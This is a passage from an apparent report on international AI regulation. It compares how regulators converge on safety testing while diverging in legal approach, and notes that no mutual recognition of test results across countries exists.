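Daws and the institute mostly describe different things, so both can be right. Daws compares what regulators ask of a product, while the institute compares foreign policies. *Who Governs the Machine? (2026)* cites research that found regulators converging on safety and transparency while their legal techniques and international positions diverged. The ten texts fit this combined view better than either account alone. Most of them support some form of testing, but they have no common list of what to test for.

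Technical practice may be converging faster than law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives Shanghai AI Laboratory's frontier tests as an example, though it also cites research that found Chinese companies knew about such tests but had not adopted them systematically.

The World Internet Conference experts proposed, as a practical next step, that the major economies recognize each other's test results and certificates in high-risk fields. Those economies would then have to agree on what a test must cover, who may run it and what counts as a pass. None of the ten texts creates such an arrangement, so a company that wants to sell the same medical chatbot in Shanghai, Paris and Chicago cannot rely on any of them to make one country's test count in another.
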